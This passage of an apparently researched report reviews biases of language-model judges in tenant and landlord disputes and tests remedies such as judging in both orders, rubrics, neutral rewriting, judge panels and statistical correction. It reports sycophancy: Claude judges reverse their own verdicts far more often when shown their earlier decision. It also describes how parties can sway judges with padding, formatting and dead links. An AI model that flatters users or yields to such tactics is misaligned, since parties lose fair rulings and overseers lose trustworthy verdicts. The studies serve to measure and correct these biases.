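GPT-5-nano appears hardest to influence in the second column, but a single argument changed its verdict 82% of the time. Suttle and Lillis infer that weak judges cannot tell which of two competing arguments is better, so the stronger advocate gains less. Gemini's low figures in both columns suggest it relied more on its own analysis.

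The one-sided test also shows that a model can give a consistent verdict and still be easily swayed. Qwen3-32B gave its usual verdict 94% of the time when it read no arguments, but it almost always switched when it read only an argument for the other side. A landlord who does not answer the tenant's claim would take a large risk before such a judge.

Suttle and Lillis then showed each judge its own earlier decision before the argument against it. The share of changed verdicts rose from 11% to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 29% to 88% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking. They attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user it is talking to. If a platform let the losing party object in the same conversation, objecting might be the most effective simple tactic with these models. The other party would presumably want to respond, and its response would probably remove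 much of the effect.

### Whether better drafting is a bias

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, a tenant who used GPT-5.1 against a landlord who used GPT-4o would have won about 73% of evenly matched disputes. That is 23 percentage points above an even chance, close to the effect of hiring a lawyer in the New Jersey wage disputes, for the price of a chatbot subscription. Choosing a model is therefore a simple way for a party to improve its chances.

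It is harder to call this a bias, because a better model may find better arguments. Suttle and Lillis looked for evidence of this by having two copies of GPT-4o argue against each other, only one of which had read the real lawyers' arguments. They did the same with GPT-5.1, using four judges for each model. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight comparisons, with an average win rate of about 61% for GPT-4o and 54% for GPT-5.1, but only one of the eight results was significant on its own.

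The legal points matter, and the weaker advocate gained more from a list of them. But when both advocates had the list, the gap between them barely narrowed, so most of GPT-5.1's advantage must come from how it used the points. It may have reasoned more tightly, which a judge should reward, or phrased its arguments more persuasively, which a judge should mostly ignore.

GPT-5.1 also emphasized different points. Its main argument concerned the wording of the law in 35% of its submissions, compared with 14% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's main argument concerned the law's purpose in 66% of its submissions. Submissions that relied mainly on the wording won more often. Both models argued the same cases, so the difference between them reflects a choice, even though a weak case may leave an advocate with nothing better than an appeal to purpose. The classification is shaky, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled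 the arguments and matched the human labels for the main argument in only half of a sample of 50.

Human experts did not settle whether the model judges were rewarding quality. Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and picked the argument more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, or 56%, when guessing would give about 50%.

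Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, choosing its arguments 66% and 59% of the time, which supports the view that it is the better advocate. Neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although the judge models consistently rated it least persuasive. The graduates chose its arguments 44% and 49% of the time, close to chance. The models may have been penalizing GPT-4o for something that a trained reader does not mind.

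Self-preference is unlikely to explain this, because judges from several developers, including OpenAI, ranked GPT-4o last. But two graduates who barely agree are a poor standard, and each model's win rate with them has a margin of error of about 10 points. A better drafting model probably provides both real advocacy and polish, in unknown proportions.

The distinction matters little to a party in practice. The stronger model helped before all 20 judges, so a party can benefit without knowing which judge the tribunal uses. It still has to know which model argues best, and GPT-5.1 is no longer current. All the advocates were models, so the trials do not show how a tenant's own four sentences would fare against a good model.

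### How many arguments to make

A party also has to decide how many arguments to make. Suttle and Lillis had Claude Sonnet 4.5 count the separate points in every submission and checked how often the side with more points won.

| Judge | Side with more arguments won | Statistically significant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro, smaller budget | 42.6% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro, larger budget | 44.7% | Yes |
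| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 45.5% | Yes |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 48.4% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger budget | 52.0% | No |
| GPT-5-nano, medium reasoning | 54.2% | Yes |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 54.7% | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 58.8% | Yes |

Eight of the 20 configurations had a significant preference about the number of arguments. Three preferred fewer, and five preferred more (GPT-5-nano and all four versions of Qwen). A party that does not know which model will judge therefore has no reliable reason to add arguments just to have more of them. Mixing types of argument, such as those based on the wording of a law and those based on earlier decisions, made little difference to most judges.

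These figures are not evidence of length bias, because every submission had a limit of 300 words. An advocate who made more points had fewer words for each, so the judges that preferred fewer arguments may have favored properly developed ones.

The figures may also partly reflect which advocate wrote each submission. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 4.3 points per submission on average, while the other advocates made 3.5 to 3.8. The side that made more points was therefore often Claude, and a judge that favored Claude's submissions for other reasons would appear to favor submissions with more points. A cleaner test would have one advocate write the same case with two points and with five.

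Arguments are difficult to count. When two research assistants counted the points in 50 submissions, their counts matched only once, because one of them split arguments more finely than the other.

### Merchants and customers before human moderators

A tribunal that leaves the decision to a person still faces these problems. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), people who judged AI-written debates about detective stories moved toward the side that used a manipulative style. They were also right more often when the side with the correct answer spoke first.

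Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Power Echoes*, tested how people decide disputes much like the one over the deposit. They took 100 real disputes between customers and merchants from Dianping, a Chinese review platform, each with a customer's complaint and the merchant's response. They then added one feature at a time to one side's text, such as a reference to a platform rule, technical vocabulary, or vague and irrelevant sentences that only added length.

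Fifty people said which side they supported, on a five-point scale. Half worked alone, and the other half also saw a suggestion that they believed came from an AI. The researchers had actually written all the suggestions in advance, using the verdicts and reasons of real volunteer moderators. No language model judged anything, so the study measures how people decide with and without advice they attribute to a machine.

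Cited rules, technical vocabulary and added length each shifted support toward the merchant among the people who worked alone. A cited rule raised the share of them who chose "support the merchant" by 9.3 percentage points. This happened whichever side cited the rule, so a customer who cited one may have helped the merchant.

Added length had a similar effect. When the customer's text was the padded one, the two answers in favor of the merchant together gained almost 12 points. In interviews, participants described extra text from merchants as explanation and extra text from customers as irrelevant or emotional. They also found technical terms credible from merchants and contrived from customers.

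The same sentence can therefore help a merchant and hurt a customer. If human reviewers treat landlords and tenants this way, padding would mainly help the landlord. However, Li and colleagues tested ten features, and the results for rules, vocabulary and length are only moderately strong, so one of them could easily be due to chance. It is unknown whether judge models also discount the weaker party's words.

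With the supposed AI advice, technical vocabulary no longer had a significant effect, and length had a weaker one. Padding the customer's text still hurt the customer, and padding the merchant's text now tended to hurt the merchant. Some participants said the advice directed them to the points in dispute. But the advice came from carefully selected human reasons, and a real model might pass on its own preference for longer text.

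Cited rules had more influence on people who received the advice. In cases with cited rules, their support for the merchant was 8.3 points higher than that of people who worked alone. The order of the two statements had no significant effect in either group, but each group made fewer than 90 judgments with the order reversed, too few to rule out a modest effect.

Li and colleagues had also added web links that led to no content. In the group with the advice, these links shifted support toward the side that included them, although they made no significant difference to people working alone. One participant trusted the citations more because an AI had supposedly verified them, and assumed that a dead link might still work on another platform. A human reviewing an AI-drafted award could make the same mistake and approve a source that neither the reviewer nor the model has opened.

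## Remedies and what they cost

A human reviewer can overlook the same dead link or padded paragraph as the judge model, so an operator does better to deal with a bias before there is a draft award. Remedies are rarely too expensive. Soumik puts the price of judging a pair of texts twice, with written reasons, at about a tenth of a cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.5 cents for Claude Sonnet 4. Real submissions are longer, but the bill would still be a tiny fraction of $1,200. The drawbacks that matter are wrong verdicts and unfairness to a party who has little help with writing.

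### Both orders, written reasons and a rubric

To judge in both orders, the operator runs the case once with the tenant's submission first and once with the landlord's first. If the same party wins both times, the verdict stands. If not, the operator records a tie.

Soumik tested this on five judges, along with two changes to the prompt. One requires a step-by-step analysis before the verdict, and the other supplies a rubric of accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, each scored from 1 to 5. A combined version puts both changes in one prompt and runs it in each order. The table shows how often each judge matched the human verdict on 400 MT-Bench pairs. A judge's tie counts as a match only if the human verdict was also a tie.

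| Judge | Simple prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

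The combination raised agreement by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.5 for Llama. It made no clear difference for the other two models.

Part of this gain may be useless to a tribunal that has to name a winner, because it may come from calling more ties. People called 97 of the 400 pairs ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash called 17 pairs ties with the simple prompt and 65 with the combination, and those 48 extra ties could account for its whole net gain of 30 matches. Claude's gain from reasoning alone is more useful. Its ties fell from 98 to 14 while its matches rose from 232 to 261, so it must have picked the same winner as people did in at least 247 pairs, compared with at most 232 before.

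Soumik also tested the remedies on 200 pairs of answers from LLMBar, a test set where one answer in each pair is clearly better and the other has some superficial appeal.

| Judge | Simple prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
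| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.9% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

Here, judging each pair in both orders lowered accuracy for every judge, by as much as 11.1 points for GPT-4o. Each pair has a right answer, so a tie counts as an error, and some correct verdicts became ties when the judge's choice changed with the order. Reasoning did not lower any judge's score on either test set.

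Judging in both orders addresses only position bias, because length, headings and citations stay the same when the texts swap places. Reasoning weakened the preference for markdown, from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude and from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a formatted submission would still have a 75% to 80% chance of winning an otherwise even case. Under the combined remedy, Claude's score rose again to +0.73. No remedy reduced length bias in all five judges, and the combined remedy moved four of them toward longer text.

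The rubric did little by itself, and it could be unfair in a dispute because a tenant who writes badly will lose points for clarity and completeness even if the photographs prove the case. Criteria taken from the dispute, such as whether the burn goes beyond ordinary wear and what the repair should cost, would give less weight to good writing, but Soumik did not test such criteria.

### When the two orders disagree

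The loss on LLMBar disappears if the ties are broken, even by a coin toss. The coin would get about half of them right, and so does a judge that sees each of those pairs once, in a random order. For a tribunal that must name a winner, judging in both orders therefore leaves average accuracy about the same, but it warns the tribunal when a particular verdict is unstable.

The operator then needs a rule for the unstable cases. Tribunals already use the burden of proof when the evidence is even, but a changed verdict doesn't show that the evidence is even. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, point out that a judge model's tie can mean that the two texts are equally good, that people might also hesitate over them, or that the model missed a difference people see clearly. In the last case, applying the burden of proof would make a party lose because the model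 misread its submission.

Ruling against the party with the burden of proof whenever the verdict changes with the order could hurt that party more than the position bias did. In the divided appeals that Suttle and Lillis used, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 18% of trials when the order changed. The party with the burden would lose all of those cases instead of about half, which would lower its chance of winning by 9 percentage points, worth about $108 in the deposit dispute. Being in the worse position instead of a random one would lower its chance by only 6.5 points. The other party would also have a reason to make the case confusing, since inconsistent verdicts would go its way.

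It may be unclear who has the burden of proof. The tenant is claiming the money, but the landlord may have to prove the damage. A changed verdict also does not show which question the model was unsure about, and if the doubt is over what "ordinary wear" means, no burden of proof applies.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends declaring a tie or sending the case to a person when the verdict changes with the order. Sending it to a person makes more sense for a tribunal, and is practical if the judge is fairly stable. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a person would decide about 18 in 100 cases like those appeals. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on the news summaries of Zhang and colleagues, a person would probably decide nine cases in ten, so the tribunal would gain little from using the model.

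### Warning the judge

An operator can add a sentence to the prompt that describes a bias and tells the judge to avoid it. Alternatively, the operator can ask the judge for a verdict and then add two further steps, in which the judge checks its decision for that bias and decides again. Yin and colleagues tested both methods with 500 pairs for each bias. The table shows the share of verdicts that stayed the same in both orders for position bias, and the share of correct verdicts for the other biases.

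| Bias and judge | Standard prompt | With a warning | After self-review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length, Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| Length, Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| Formatting, Gemma 4 26B | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |
| Position, Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4% | 85.6% | 91.8% |
| Position, gpt-oss-120b | 80.0% | 83.9% | 78.2% |
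| Citations, Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Warnings worked best against invented citations and hardly helped with length or formatting bias. Self-review helped in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias; the exception was position bias in gpt-oss-120b.

For length bias, a general self-review, which does not name the bias, was less effective than one that does. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 94.0% to only 94.8% with the general version, so the operator has to know to ask about length. Yin and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the general version is nearly as good.

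In the new tests for citations and formatting, the wrong answer was always the one with the citations or formatting being tested. A judge that had only learned to mark down answers with citations would therefore have scored very well on the citation tests. In a real dispute, that judge would penalize a tenant for correctly citing a housing statute.

### Checking citations and taking them out of view

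An operator can check each citation in two steps. Software first looks up the source in a database, which takes little effort and catches invented sources. A person or a model then compares the cited passage with the claim it is supposed to support, which catches real but irrelevant sources. The second step requires the text of the source, so the operator would have to ask each party to attach the passage. An unrepresented tenant who mistypes a case number should get a chance to correct it, so that the operator doesn't penalize honest mistakes along with fraud.

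Even an honest citation can influence a model judge too much. Zhao and colleagues built pairs of answers with the same content, one of which also displayed its sources. On one set of questions, with an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 picked the answer with sources 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Strict instructions to ignore citations removed the advantage.

The strict instructions also made the judges less likely to favor a more complete answer. In a separate set of 100 pairs, both answers were correct, but the one with citations left out a step of the argument. Two human annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. When the prompt told the judges to put correctness first, Claude chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek 79.0%, and their remaining verdicts were ties. Under the strictest wording, GPT-5.5 chose it 2% of the time. The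 judges could still spot a plainly wrong answer, so an operator who tested them only on easy cases would not have noticed the problem.

Zhao and colleagues recovered nearly all of the lost verdicts by splitting the judging into two separate calls. The first call turns the answers into plain records that list the conclusion, supporting steps and any gaps, but omit the display of sources. The second call compares the records without access to the original answers. With this method, all three judges chose the complete answer in 97% to 100% of cases. It costs about 2 cents per comparison, five to six times as much as a single call. However, because the first call notes what is missing from each answer, much of the judging may happen before the comparison.

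If the record in a dispute left out the housing statute, the tenant would lose part of their case. The operator would want the record to keep what the source says and drop only the signs of prestige.

### One plain format

Software can delete headings, bullet points and asterisks from every submission without calling a model. This removes the formatting advantage and harms nobody as long as lists and tables remain readable.

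Length is harder to equalize. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests cutting both texts to the length of the shorter one plus 20%. That may be harmless when a developer compares chatbots, but in a dispute, a landlord with a simple case could file four sentences and thereby limit the tenant to about five. A word limit that both sides know in advance is fairer.

A more thorough remedy has a model rewrite both submissions in the same plain style. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested this on complaints from a US consumer finance regulator's database. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini first rewrote each complaint in 36 styles that imitated people of different ages, places, education and social status, with instructions to keep every fact. Both models and a third system, Jev, then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing. Complaints in the styles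 of older, college-educated and higher-status writers did slightly better, but no gap in money awards exceeded half a percentage point.

As a remedy, GPT-4o-mini rewrote 18,000 of these versions as neutral, polite, chronological text before the decision. With GPT-4o-mini also as the judge, the education gap shrank by 94% and the status gap by 87%, and the judge responded to real differences in the facts about as strongly as before. With Jev, which returns a probability for each outcome, the same rewriting reversed two of the gaps. The rewriting also did not make individual decisions more stable, as two versions of one complaint could still lead to different decisions about money.

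Rewriting can change the facts as well. Two other models compared a sample of the study's rewrites with the originals. One found that 3.3% of the rewrites contained a change that could affect the outcome, and the other found 11.7%. If a rewrite turns "the carpet had thinned by the door" into "the carpet was damaged by the door", the tenant has conceded the landlord's point without knowing it. Each party should therefore approve its rewritten text, much as parties check the summaries in the American Arbitration Association's tool. This safeguard is weakest for a tenant with little help, who may not see why one word matters.

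Rewriting would remove formatting, much of the padding and part of the advantage of matching the judge's style. It would not add the dates of the photographs if the tenant forgot them, so a party with a better adviser would still have the better submission.

### Several judges instead of one

An operator might hope that several models would even out each other's quirks, as a tribunal of three people is supposed to. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two arrangements in *Judging with Many Minds*. In a debate, one model gives a verdict, a critic attacks it and offers its own, and the first model keeps or changes its verdict. The debate lasts three rounds. In a panel, several models judge independently, and a presiding model reads their verdicts and either selects one or writes its own.

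The table shows results with GPT-4o-mini as the main judge on 439 pairs. The last column gives the share of verdicts that stayed the same after the researchers padded the worse answer.

| Arrangement | Same verdict after swapping | Same verdict after padding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One judge | 79.3% | 78.9% |
| Debate with a copy of itself, one round | 66.3% | 70.4% |
| Debate with a copy of itself, three rounds | 69.2% | 70.8% |
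| Four judges, the presiding model writes the verdict | 85.4% | 76.8% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. Every pairing of judge and critic became less consistent after the first round, and further rounds did not reverse the drop. But they had encouraged the critic to disagree, and a judge that changes its verdict more often will look less consistent even if it favors neither side. Some of the drop may therefore be added randomness rather than bias, though randomness is also undesirable in a tribunal.

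The panel made verdicts less dependent on order but did not reduce the effect of padding. Panels of only two models were generally worse than a single judge. The four-judge version takes five calls.

Panels cannot correct a preference that all their members share. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method, UDA, has the same weakness. Its training pulls each of its ten chatbot judges toward the average of all ten. When a judge rates a pair of answers, a small neural network compares both with the judge's own answer to the same question, to detect any resemblance in style, and adjusts how much the verdict counts. On 100 new questions, the judges' bias in rating themselves had ranged from −21% to +56%; with UDA it ranged from −15% to +4%, and the average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

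The simple average of the ten judges' ratings did better still, with a correlation of 0.89. When the researchers withheld the judge's own answer from the network, the judges agreed with one another more, but their correlation with people's ratings fell to 0.51. Agreement among models is therefore poor evidence that they are right. If all ten prefer chatbot prose to a tenant's own sentences, making them agree more closely only makes the tenant's disadvantage more uniform.

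### A judge from another family

The operator can remove a judge's preference for text from its own model family by asking both parties which chatbot they used and assigning a judge from a different developer. This requires no extra model calls, but it depends on honest answers, and a party may have used several chatbots or may not know which model runs inside its word processor. Drawing the judge at random from several developers after both sides have filed needs no disclosure and prevents a party from planning a match, though one could still occur by chance.

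Neither version helps the tenant who writes without a chatbot, because models from many developers rate machine-written text higher than human-written text. Rewriting both submissions helps that tenant more.

Changing the judge may also change who wins a dispute, even if neither model favors text from its own family. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), GPT-5.1 judged pairs of texts that it had written, so self-preference could not favor either one. As a check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 80 of the same samples for faithfulness to their sources. The two judges' rankings had a correlation of only about 0.4.

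### Statistical correction

DIAL, by Cai and colleagues, estimates how strongly each judge favors a position, subtracts that effect, and uses a small number of human verdicts to bring the ranking closer to human opinion. In a test with five order-sensitive judges, its predictions of human verdicts stayed stable even when only 5% of the comparisons appeared in reversed order. Like AlpacaEval's length correction, DIAL is limited to items that take part in many comparisons, and the tenant's submission takes part in only one. A tribunal could still use DIAL's first step, the estimate of position bias, on its old cases to find out whether its judge has one.

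*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a correction that does work on individual cases. The judge first states how confident it is that the first text is better. The method, CallM, treats a bias as a group of cases in which this confidence is systematically wrong:

bias in a group = | share of cases in which people preferred the first text − judge's average confidence in it |

The paper calculates the gap between the judge's confidence and people's preferences separately for different levels of confidence, and takes the largest gap as the bias. If the judge is 80% confident whenever the first text is much longer, but people prefer that text only 65% of the time, the bias is 15 points. A learning program uses numerical summaries of the texts to search a large set of human-labeled comparisons for groups with such gaps, then adjusts the judge's confidence in new cases. The researchers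 don't have to specify which biases to look for, although the program did better on length when they named that bias.

Across five data sets, CallM typically reduced the error by 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best of the other methods reduced it by 36%, 22% and 31%, respectively. CallM also raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average, and it requires only one call to the judge for each new case.

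CallM needs many human labels. Its largest gains came from data sets with more than 50,000 comparisons. On one with about 3,000, averaging the judge's confidence over both orders reduced position bias more than CallM did, unless the researchers named the bias. Even a large institution such as the American Arbitration Association, which trained its tool on more than 1,500 awards, may have too few decisions for CallM to work well.

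CallM also treats the human verdicts as correct. When Li and colleagues padded a customer's complaint, people's decisions shifted toward the merchant. A correction trained on decisions like those would teach the judge model to shift against a tenant whose complaint was padded.
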